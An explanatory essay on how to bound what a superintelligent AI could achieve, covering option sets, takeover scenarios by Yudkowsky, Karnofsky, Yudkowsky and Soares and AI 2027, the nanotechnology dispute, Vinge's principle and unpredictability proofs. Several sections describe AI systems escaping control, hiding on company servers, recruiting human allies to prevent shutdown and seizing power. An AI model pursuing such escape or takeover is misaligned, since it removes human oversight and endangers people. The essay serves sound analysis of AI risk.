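# Bounding What a Superintelligent System Could Achieve

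## The question, and what counts as a bound

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who plan for such a system, or who argue about whether anyone should build it, need some idea of what it could do, such as how fast it could cure diseases or whether it could escape from the people guarding it. Claims about this usually give either a lower bound, which is a level of achievement the system could at least reach, or an upper bound, which is a level it could not exceed.

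Lower bounds are much easier to argue for than upper bounds. One working plan is enough to show that a planner could reach some result. To show that no plan reaches it, a person seems to need to consider every plan, and a smarter planner will have some plans that the person cannot think of. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an article from a reference website on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), compares this to tenth-century scholars trying to set limits on twentieth-century technology. They would have reasoned from the materials and trades they knew, which did not include electric power, so many of their limits would have been far too low. But a scholar who held that nobody in the twentieth century would live to the age of three hundred would have been right. It is difficult to tell in advance which limits will hold.

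### What superintelligence means

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people at nearly everything, from creative work in science to wise judgement and dealing with others. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on. Its weakness is that it compares the system with individual brains, while people do most of their hardest work, such as designing an airliner, in groups.

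Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter threshold in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must work about ten times faster than they do. The experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. The date is fixed because people can do more with better tools, which would keep raising the human standard. Without a fixed date, the experts could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans would no longer improve its work. They rejected this definition partly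 because it could lead people to conclude, mistakenly, that humans would have become obsolete.

A definition of this kind contains a lower bound. Twenty thousand experts put 200,000 working years into a problem in a decade, and a system that meets the threshold must beat their result in about one year. How much that guarantees depends on the problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that a group of that size is roughly an entire specialised research field. If a field that large has worked on a disease for ten years without finding a cure, a system could do better than the field and still not find one. So the definition guarantees least on the problems where people most want to know the answer, and it gives no upper bound.

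Superintelligence also does not make a system perfect. Arbital's *Superintelligent* ranks performance within a domain from subhuman, through several grades of superhuman, to optimal, where nothing better is possible. People can already play tic-tac-toe optimally, so a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human at it. In a real game against a person across a table, the allowed marks are the same, but the system can do more than make marks and might distract or sabotage its opponent.

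### The option set and its best result

That range has a name. The option set is all the plans open to an agent in a situation, whether or not anyone has thought of them. The situation includes the agent's resources and the time it has. Call the option set A, and let V(a) be the result that plan a would bring on some stated measure, such as lives saved or money earned. (If the outcome depends on chance, V(a) is the average result.) The best result over the whole option set is then

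V* = max V(a), where the maximum runs over every plan a in A.

V* is the quantity to bound. For any plan a in A, V(a) is a lower bound, since V(a) ≤ V*. An upper bound is a number U such that V(a) ≤ U for every plan a in A, including plans nobody has thought of.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) explains the limits of early AI programs with an example that also shows how much these two tasks can differ in difficulty. In a system of logic with five axioms and one rule of inference, a program looking for a five-line proof has 3,125 combinations to check, which is easy. For a fifty-line proof it has about 8.9 × 10^34, which is too many for the fastest supercomputers. Someone who believes a theorem has a fifty-line proof can show this by writing the proof down, but someone who doubts it must either check every combination or find an argument that rules them all out.

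Any serious upper bound on what a superintelligence could achieve has to rest on a premise that holds for every option available to it. For example, no plan for treating a disease can save more patients than have the disease, and we know this without examining each plan. When such a bound fails, it is usually because its premise holds only for the options its author had in mind.

V* describes the best available plan, and a superintelligence might not find that plan. It helps to name two more quantities. Let V_S be the best result that the system could find and carry out, and let V_H be the best result among the plans in A that humans have thought of. Then, for a superintelligence,

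V_H ≤ V_S ≤ V*.

The right-hand inequality is true by definition, so any upper bound on V* also limits the system. The left-hand inequality is an assumption, which Arbital calls instrumental efficiency. It means that nobody should expect a superintelligence to follow one policy when a human can think of another that would serve the system's goals better. This seems reasonable for a system that is superior to humans at every task. It is much less reasonable for a system that excels at some tasks and does poorly at others, and Genewein and colleagues allow that real AI systems may well remain this uneven. For such a system, a human plan still gives a lower bound on V*, but the system might fail to find the plan or to carry out one of its steps.

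A capability ceiling is an upper bound on skill or effect in a stated domain, under stated resources and time. A claim that omits any of these has no definite meaning. For example, "The system cannot read this encrypted message" might be true if the system has one machine for a month, but false if it has a million machines for a century. It might also be false if the system can contact the recipient and ask for the contents.

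Skill and effect need separate treatment too. The best-known theoretical ceiling on skill is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run in full. Genewein and colleagues describe it as the upper end of the scale of machine intelligence, because no agent can earn a higher average reward across all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. Other agents can still earn more than AIXI in some environments, and we can't work out from its average reward how many patients it could cure in the actual world.

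Finally, a true upper bound can be useless. Arbital gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect the wearer. A bound can change a decision only if it lies below the level at which the danger or benefit begins to matter.

### Three meanings of "could"

Much disagreement about what a superintelligence could do comes from the word "could". The sentence "a superintelligence could cure this disease" might mean that a cure is physically possible, meaning that some treatment consistent with the laws of physics and the workings of the human body would get rid of the disease. It might mean that a cure is achievable, meaning that a particular system, with a particular laboratory and budget, could find the treatment, test it and get it to patients by a certain date. Or it might be a forecast that the system probably would do this,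 given its goals, the permissions people grant it, the opposition it meets and its luck.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the answers differ. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and let V be the number of deaths from it that the system prevents over the next ten years.

If a complete cure is physically possible, the upper bound is 1,000,000 lives saved, because that is how many people would otherwise die. No system could save more, however intelligent it is.

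To bound what is achievable, suppose doctors already know one preventive measure that would avert 10,000 deaths a year if anyone paid for it, and the system has the money to pay. Over ten years, the system could then prevent at least 100,000 deaths without discovering anything, which gives a lower bound. Suppose also that every new treatment takes at least four years to develop and test before patients receive it. During those four years the system has only the known measure, which averts 40,000 deaths. In the remaining six years a perfect cure could avert all 600,000, so the ceiling falls to 640,000. This ceiling depends on the delay applying to every new treatment. It would fail if a drug already on sale for another illness turned out to work, because patients could have it much sooner.

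Forecasting what will probably happen requires other inputs. If a forecaster gives the system an even chance of finding a cure at the four-year mark and expects the cure to reach half the patients, her average estimate is that the cure will prevent 150,000 deaths. This is not a bound of either kind, since the true figure could be well above it or zero. The forecast would also change if the owners used the system for advertising instead, even though its abilities would be the same.

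Whatever happens must have been achievable, and whatever is achievable must be physically possible. A physical upper bound therefore limits what any system can achieve, and a limit on what a system can achieve also limits what it will do. In the other direction, one actual cure proves that a cure was achievable and that physics allows it. The reverse inferences are invalid, though people often make them.

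The most common mistake is to assume that whatever is physically possible is achievable. Bostrom comes close to this in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short essays, where he wrote that a superintelligence could develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies because it would, by definition, be much better at inventing than humans are. Greater inventive ability is a good reason to expect more inventions, but it does not show which possible technologies would arrive or how soon. Those depend on what the inventor has to work with. People can make the same mistake with very large physical estimates. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the matter and energy humanity might eventually reach by colonising space would support at least 10^85 computational operations, or 10^58 emulated human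 lives. That is a lower bound on the resources of a civilisation spread across much of the accessible universe, and it has almost no bearing on what one system in one data centre could achieve next year.

The known limits of physics and logic do not settle the matter either. Genewein and colleagues list several, but concede that the list does not make it easy to predict whether an ASI could "cure" ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

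Some people make the opposite mistake and treat a forecast as a ceiling. "Its owners would never let it do that" may be a sound prediction about the owners, but it doesn't limit what the system could do if they changed their minds or lost control.

### Where the question comes from

The modern form of the question goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could build a better one, which could do the same again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He declined to speculate about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993)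 argued that when superhuman intelligence arrives, "our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Yet the same essay contains a lower-bound argument, in which a prisoner is locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that after some years of thought the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He called a mind that is only faster than a human's weakly superhuman. He found it hard to say anything precise about strong superhumanity, which requires a better mind as well as a faster one, and he doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" as too confused to be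 useful. He argued that human-level AI would be a stage on the way to superintelligence, perhaps a very brief one, and in a later chapter of the book he sketched how such a system might take power.

Vinge's prisoner and Bostrom's sketch are scenarios, which describe the steps by which a system reaches some result. Scenarios can support only lower bounds. Other arguments for lower bounds are based on the system's superior skill, without specifying a plan, or on tests of existing AI systems. Arguments for upper bounds rely on lists of possibilities that their proponents take to be complete, on physics and the theory of computation, on the world's unpredictability, on contests in which a weaker side can still compete with a stronger one, and on inputs that intelligence cannot easily replace, such as experiments, materials and time.

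## What a written scenario establishes

A written scenario that would work is a plan in the option set, so it gives a lower bound on V*. If we find that the scenario would fail, we learn that it was never in the option set, but we learn little about the plans that are.

The same holds for a whole list of scenarios. Let L be a list of plans that people have written down and that really would work. L is then a part of A, so its best plan cannot beat the best plan in A:

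max V(a) over L ≤ max V(a) over A = V*.

Suppose a consultant lists three plans for a company and expects them to earn $2 million, $5 million and $9 million. If she is right, V* is at least $9 million. Then an accountant notices that the $9 million plan relies on a contract that has expired. The company now has good reason to believe only that V* is at least $5 million. V* has not changed, because the $9 million plan was never open to the company and so never counted towards it. V* might be $6 million or $60 million, and the accountant could rule out all three plans without learning which.

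### Four scenarios of AI takeover

The best-known scenarios about superintelligence describe AI systems taking control of the world from people. Someone who wants to show that a system would be dangerous needs only a high enough lower bound on what it could achieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, used the phrase "lower-bound model" in his 2022 post "AGI Ruin". He claimed that a sufficiently capable system with some way of affecting the world, such as an internet connection, would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power without human infrastructure. His example was a system that gets people to make a few components for it and uses them to start building microscopic machines. The machines build better ones, which eventually kill everyone at about the same moment. He thought that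 existing analysis had shown such machines to be physically attainable, and that losing a conflict with the system would be at least this bad. He had used the example for years, and in an older version, which a reader quoted in the comments on titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), he added that anything more advanced than these machines would be overkill from a human point of view. For his purpose, it does not matter how far V* lies above the bound.

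Yudkowsky's system needs extraordinary skill and very little else. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the opposite assumptions in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on Cold Takes. He supposed that each AI system has about the abilities of a person working remotely from a computer, and that for some reason the systems cooperate to overthrow humanity. Their advantage is their number. In his example, training the first such system takes 10^30 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

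Both inputs are rough. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, and training took the same amount, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival date, around 2036, and said that the central estimates in the report he drew on would give a larger population. He also expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which would increase their number after the first year.

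The rest of Karnofsky's argument is less exact. To win, the copies must stop people from switching off their computers. In an appendix he called "necessarily speculative", he suggested that they might recruit human allies, acquire property through them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own servers. He did not rely on any one of these methods. He mainly argued that a population comparable to humanity's, with human skills and a common aim, would threaten civilisation, and that people should not count on any particular way of stopping it. This judgement seems reasonable, but the arithmetic does not prove it. If he is right, his conclusion also applies to a superintelligence with the same computing power, since it could do whatever the less capable copies could.

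Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, devoted the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story in which a company, Galvanic, loses control of its AI model, Sable, and humanity dies out. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they used the story to suggest that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would beat us, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without breaks. But they gave Sable some abilities that current models lack. It has a human-like long-term memory, and it performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. AI in Context dropped both from its retelling, and suggested in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* that more capable versions of existing technology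 might be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction", because a few choices that each seem plausible are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. They are confident about the ending because they think many paths lead there. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they added that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book rather than on the story's details. They explained in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" path among the plausible ones. This choice doesn't weaken the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligent system could achieve.

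A review in Lawfare said the book leaves several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected that the book relies on parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence, and that nothing could prove its claims false. In their account of the story, the book's authors partly concede the complaint about evidence. If the story is an illustration, a reader who wants a lower bound from it must check that each step would work.

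In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict accurately how AI will develop. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. Its systems become superhuman programmers in March 2027 and superintelligent by December. The story has two endings. In one, competition between the United States and China leads both countries to hand more and more of their economies and governments to AI systems, and by 2030 the systems no longer need people and kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down long enough to build AI that humans can keep under control.

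The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, but presented the result as one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Co-author Eli Lifland told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to get the main developments right and then filled in details they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving the specific goals of the story's AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

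Lifland also described a problem with writing down whatever is most likely at each point. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always chose the most likely next month would never include it. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 84%.

The team also tried to write an ending in which things go well even though a pause of two or three months is too short to make AI safe, but Lifland said they could not write a version that seemed realistic, which he thought was worth knowing. This is some evidence that the problem is hard, but the asymmetry applies to hopeful plans as well as frightening ones, and a small team's failure to think of a good plan does not show that humanity has none. The same limit applies to the invitation from Yudkowsky and Soares to write an optimistic story in equal detail. In their experience, such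 stories tend to rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

### When a scenario gives a valid bound

A scenario gives a lower bound only if every step is feasible and the system has the resources the scenario assumes.

A step that would work on its own may fail as part of the plan. It might take too long, use up money that a later step needs, or alert people who then intervene. Those people are part of the situation, so their actions can change the option set. If they read a published plan and fix the security hole it depends on, the plan stops being available and V* may fall. Pointing out that a plan would never have worked does not change the option set or V*.

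A scenario's lower bound applies only to systems with the resources the scenario assumes. Yudkowsky's system starts with little more than a connection to the outside world. Karnofsky's copies need an enormous amount of computing power, which someone must give them or fail to keep from them. By 2030 the systems in *AI 2027* have robots, factories and the trust of two governments. Even if every step of that scenario is feasible, it shows what a superintelligence could do after people have willingly deployed it for years, and sets no lower bound for a system that its owners keep in one guarded data centre.

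### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's scenario depends on molecular nanotechnology, whose feasibility scientists have disputed for decades. The engineer Eric Drexler championed this idea of assembling objects molecule by molecule, using tiny versions of factory parts such as gears and belts, and set out theoretical designs in a 1991 thesis. A research group called the Nanofactory Collaboration later tried to turn the idea into a working device. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desktop, that would convert simple hydrocarbons such as propane into atomically precise products made of a diamond-like material. Such a machine would multiply very quickly if it could also build copies of itself, which is why it appears in stories about takeover.

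Chemists objected that a machine cannot place atoms the way a bricklayer places bricks. *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes an objection that controlling a reaction takes a fairly large group of other atoms to bring the ingredients together and guide them until they react. The device that did this would be "something very much like an enzyme", one of the large molecules that control reactions in living cells. If so, a molecular builder would have to resemble biology more than a factory. This would rule out many of the rigid machines that Drexler's supporters have in mind, but not tiny self-copying machinery in general, since bacteria already exist.

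titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, looked into what happened when people tried to build the diamond version. As far as he could tell, all of the collaboration's own publications were theoretical. In a typical paper, researchers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Lowering the atoms onto the surface was easy. The trouble came when the tool moved away, because bringing the atoms back with it took less energy than leaving them behind. With a germanium tip the placement failed in four simulations out of five, and with a silicon tip it failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked reliably, which titotal found hard to believe. One experimental team joined the project, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Getting an image of the diamond surface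 was so difficult that researchers had no practical way of telling whether they had placed an atom on it. The team switched to silicon and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

titotal guessed that at the current rate of research this technology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. He also accepted that it is very hard to show that a technology will never work when it breaks no law of physics.

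Nobody has shown that the step is feasible, so Yudkowsky's example remains a conjecture about V* rather than an established lower bound. One commenter complained that titotal had changed the question by considering only the next decade or so and assuming no intelligence explosion. That criticism is fair if the aim is to say what a superintelligence could do, but it does not show that the step is feasible. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence could complete a step needs some reason to think the step is possible.

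Other commenters replied that the particular route hardly matters. One thought that engineered living organisms would serve the same purpose, and another took "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for the machines, to mean the whole range of designs that combine biology with engineering. They are right that ruling out one route does not set an upper bound on V*, but each replacement is a new scenario with its own steps to check.

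The commenters also disagreed about whether the failure of a named route should make anyone less worried. One imagined a woman, Alice, who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may still be right, but her listeners should trust her prediction a little less. Another commenter thought this a poor comparison, because Yudkowsky's prediction was more like saying that a brilliant saboteur will sink the ship, with the boilers as one example of how he might do it. The reply was that if believers in the saboteur had offered their ten best methods and all ten had failed, it would be strange not to become more doubtful, so even one failure should raise some doubt.

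### Chains of steps and alternative routes

How much a written scenario should count depends on what the routes to its outcome have in common. Suppose a single plan has six steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.8^6, or about 0.26, so it will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

Fallbacks greatly improve the chance of success. If the planner has two independent ways to carry out each step, each with a 0.8 chance of working, the chance of getting through a step is 0.96 and the chance of completing all six is about 0.78. Yudkowsky and Soares said they had tried to emphasise that Sable has many options. If those options are real, Sable's overall chance of success is much higher than the chance that the one path in the story works.

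Suppose there are ten independent routes to the same result, each with a 0.1 chance of being feasible. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. Someone can therefore be fairly confident of an outcome while doubting every particular account of how it would come about. To benefit, however, the system must identify a working route or try several in turn. If it gets only one attempt and cannot tell which routes work, its chance of success is still 0.1.

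Routes to the same goal usually share some causes of failure, and this lowers the figure of 0.65. Suppose there is an even chance that one obstacle blocks all ten routes, for instance because people would always notice the preparations. Without that obstacle, each route independently has a 0.2 chance of working. Each route still has a 0.1 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 0.45. In the extreme case, where all ten routes work or none does, the chance is 0.1.

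We can answer most of the argument about the ship with the same numbers. If the routes are independent, showing that one fails reduces the chance that any of them works from 0.65 to 0.61 and doesn't change the chance that an unlisted route works. If the routes may share an obstacle, the same discovery reduces the chance from 0.45 to 0.38, because it makes the obstacle more likely. If all ten routes failed, the probability of the obstacle would rise from 0.5 to about 0.9, and the chance that an eleventh, unlisted route would work would fall from 0.1 to about 0.02.

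A refuted scenario is therefore evidence about V* to the extent that it reveals a problem other plans would also face. The difficulty of imaging a diamond surface affects only one route. titotal also argued that physical experiments are slow and that an AI would still have to wait for them. That kind of problem could delay many routes.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, because two events together can never be more likely than either one on its own. Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he also said that readers find a scenario more real and compelling than an abstract argument.

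A detailed story can seem more likely than a bare claim, probably because it supplies the causes. A reader given only the claim has to think of causes herself, and if she can't, the claim seems far-fetched. In a detailed story, each event seems to follow from the one before, and she judges how well the events fit together when she should be multiplying their probabilities.

For example, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a foreign government steals an AI company's most advanced model. If that happens, the company hurries to keep its lead and has a 0.2 chance of losing control of its AI. Without a theft, the chance is 0.05. The story in which a theft leads to a loss of control has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the total chance of losing control is 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095. A reader who had never considered theft might have put the chance of losing control at 0.05, and the story would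 give her a good reason to raise it. But she would be wrong to think the story more likely than a loss of control from any cause.

Writers also choose details that readers will believe, which may not be the ones that are true. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be full of events that would seem absurd in fiction, just as an account of social media and globalisation would have bewildered most people in 1925. They left such events out of their scenario and called the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

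Most of these details matter to a forecast but have no effect on a lower bound. Lifland gave the AI's specific goals a low probability, which is a reason to doubt that events will unfold as *AI 2027* describes, but it doesn't affect whether systems with those resources could do what they do in the story. A critic who shows that the dates are too early, or that a political decision is improbable, has also found a fault in the forecast. To remove the lower bound, she would have to show that a step could not work and that the system had no substitute for it.

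## Predicting that a better planner wins without predicting its plan

Critics who refute one takeover scenario after another may still be told that a superintelligence would find some other way. People who give this answer usually have no particular plan in mind and are arguing from the system's superior skill. If the argument works, it gives a lower bound on V_S, the best result the system could find and carry out, even though nobody can describe how the system would achieve it. Most people who use this argument start with chess, where it does work.

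### Vinge's principle

Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. He tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character has a brilliant plan, but has to think of the plan before describing it.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. A spectator who could predict every move Deep Blue was about to make could play those moves herself in another game and do at least as well as the program. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. Its programmers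 gave up the ability to do so when they built a program that played better than they did.

One reader of the article objected that a person could work through the program's calculations on paper and arrive at the same move. That is true in principle, but if a program examines 100 million positions a second and a person needs a second for each, she would take more than three years to reproduce one second of its calculations. The principle is about what people can predict without a machine, in time to use the prediction. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out, in criticising Yudkowsky and Soares, that anyone with a machine can hold her own against a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. This gives her about an even chance, though she still could not have named those moves herself.

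### Confidence in the result

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take but confident of the result it will get.

Chess players have a formula for this confidence. Under the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, each player has a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is d points above her opponent's, her expected score in a game is

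E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, an advantage of 400 gives 0.91, and an advantage of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings, tactics or plans. Over several games the forecast becomes firmer still. If we ignore draws, a player with a 400-point advantage will fail to win most of a ten-game match only about once in a thousand matches. The best chess programs are now so far ahead that, according to Windows on Theory, even the best human players have no meaningful chance against software running on an ordinary laptop.

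Arbital uses an imaginary program, RandomBlue, to show that this confidence does not come from predicting moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to each legal move. If you have no idea what it will play, you can give each of 20 legal moves 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your prediction of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly.

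Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the likely winner from the probabilities of every possible sequence of moves. People cannot do that, so their confidence that Deep Blue will win must come from knowing that it selects moves because they lead to winning. For the same reason, if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found an advantage you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. The same move from RandomBlue would probably be a blunder.

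### Options that people cannot list

A chess program chooses from a short list of legal moves, while a planner in the outside world has far more options. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its options are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and its known rules do not let people easily show that some event or goal is out of reach. Chess as an abstract game meets the first condition, but its rules determine much of what can happen. A chess match between two people in a room is much richer. *Real is rich* lists some of the extra options, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, switching pieces while nobody is looking, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

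*Real is rich* claims that almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many other things. Its more precise version of the claim is weaker. It says readers should give at least a one-in-three chance that people could not grasp the range of a superintelligence's options, unless those options are about as narrow as reporting which mathematical statements have proofs. The one-in-three figure is a judgement and was not calculated.

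A problem can be very hard without rewarding intelligence. Arbital describes a problem with one excellent solution surrounded by solutions that are all equally useless. Guessing a long random password is like this if a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A superintelligence that could only guess might do no better than a person making the same number of guesses.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies there in their minds. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gave the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but the program is easily containable in the wider world because she knows it will not reach out and tip the board over.

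An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than the people watching it. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, which produced a clock circuit by arranging transistors into a radio. The program had no general intelligence, but it searched designs that people rarely consider. Yudkowsky explained most stories of AI programs doing surprising things in the same way. A surprising solution is therefore weak evidence of superior skill unless the system also gets good results reliably.

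In the strong form, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if someone showed it to them. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the tenth century predicting how people in the twentieth would cool their houses. He might suggest building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room. Even if he drew an air conditioner by accident, he would have no reason to think it would work, because he would not know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a motor.

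A human estimate of V* can therefore be too low for two reasons. People may leave the best plan off their list, or they may list it but greatly undervalue it. More brainstorming can help them find a missing plan, but it won't correct their estimate of a plan they dismissed because they didn't know why it would work.

How far the strong form applies depends on what people know about the domain. *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as a likely case because it is complicated, poorly understood and full of weaknesses that surprised people when discovered. Chemistry is a less likely case because people understand it well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will win by means beyond human understanding has to name the domain and explain why people know so little about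 it.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

An agent might choose badly even if nobody can list all its options, so a lower bound on what it could achieve depends partly on how well it chooses compared with the people trying to second-guess it. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict.

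This applies to the agent's beliefs as well as its plans. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if it is efficient relative to us, we should never expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led us to expect the error and correct for it. The nearest existing example is large companies' share prices. These are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which will move by 10% over the next month.

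Efficiency in plans is the same assumption that underlies V_H ≤ V_S, except that the observer's best plan replaces humanity's. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* shows how efficiency depends on the observer by comparing chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur might have noticed that the 1985 program moved its queen too often, and used that habit to beat it. By 2015, an ordinary player could no longer find any such habit. If the newer program made a move that looked bad to her, she should have concluded either that the move was better than it looked or that the move she preferred was worse than it looked.

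An efficient system need not be perfect. The metaphor in the title is a machine that looks ahead to the result of every possible action and always picks the one that turns out best. Such a machine could produce the key to a strongly encrypted message at once, because some possible output is the right key. A superintelligence could not do this, according to Arbital. Even if we know a system is efficient, we do not know how far V_S lies above V_H.

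Whether real systems will be efficient across many domains is uncertain. In the mid-2010s, Arbital acknowledged that no known agent was efficient in its plans outside very limited domains, and that an expert might sometimes find a better move than a chess program had. Companies are not efficient either, since a company's share price often rises when the company corrects a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years.

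A commenter offered a short proof that any superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The commenter argued that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors, so it can predict any error that they can, and it will correct every error it knows about. The conclusion follows if the system is better than people at finding every kind of error it makes. Another commenter objected that discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter than people in only some ways, and someone conceded in reply that arguments often assume more efficiency than they need.

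### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presented Vinge's principle as a proof by contradiction. He argued that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concluded that no person could accurately predict its decisions.

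The argument works only if someone can predict all the decisions that display the system's superior intelligence. When a chess position allows only one legal move, a beginner can predict what the strongest program in the world will play, but that does not make the beginner its equal. Yampolskiy claimed only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, and accepted that people may still make better-than-chance statistical predictions.

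An observer could predict nearly all of a program's moves and still be a much weaker player. Suppose she has a 95% chance of predicting each move, independently of the others. Her chance of predicting all the moves in a 40-move game is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If she tried to copy the program by playing her predictions, she would usually play at least two wrong predictions, and against a strong opponent one bad move can lose the game.

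The proof is also compatible with limiting the set of possible outcomes, and Yampolskiy collected several examples of how to do this. Bostrom thought we could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would behave in some ways as economists expect rational agents to behave. These forecasts may be doubtful for other reasons, but they don't conflict with the proof. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes follow simpler rules on a larger scale, even though nobody can predict their details without simulating every step.

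To know that a system is safe, people need to know that its actions will not lead to certain outcomes. An upper bound on harm would assure them of this even if they could not predict its actions. Yampolskiy's proof therefore does not support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible.

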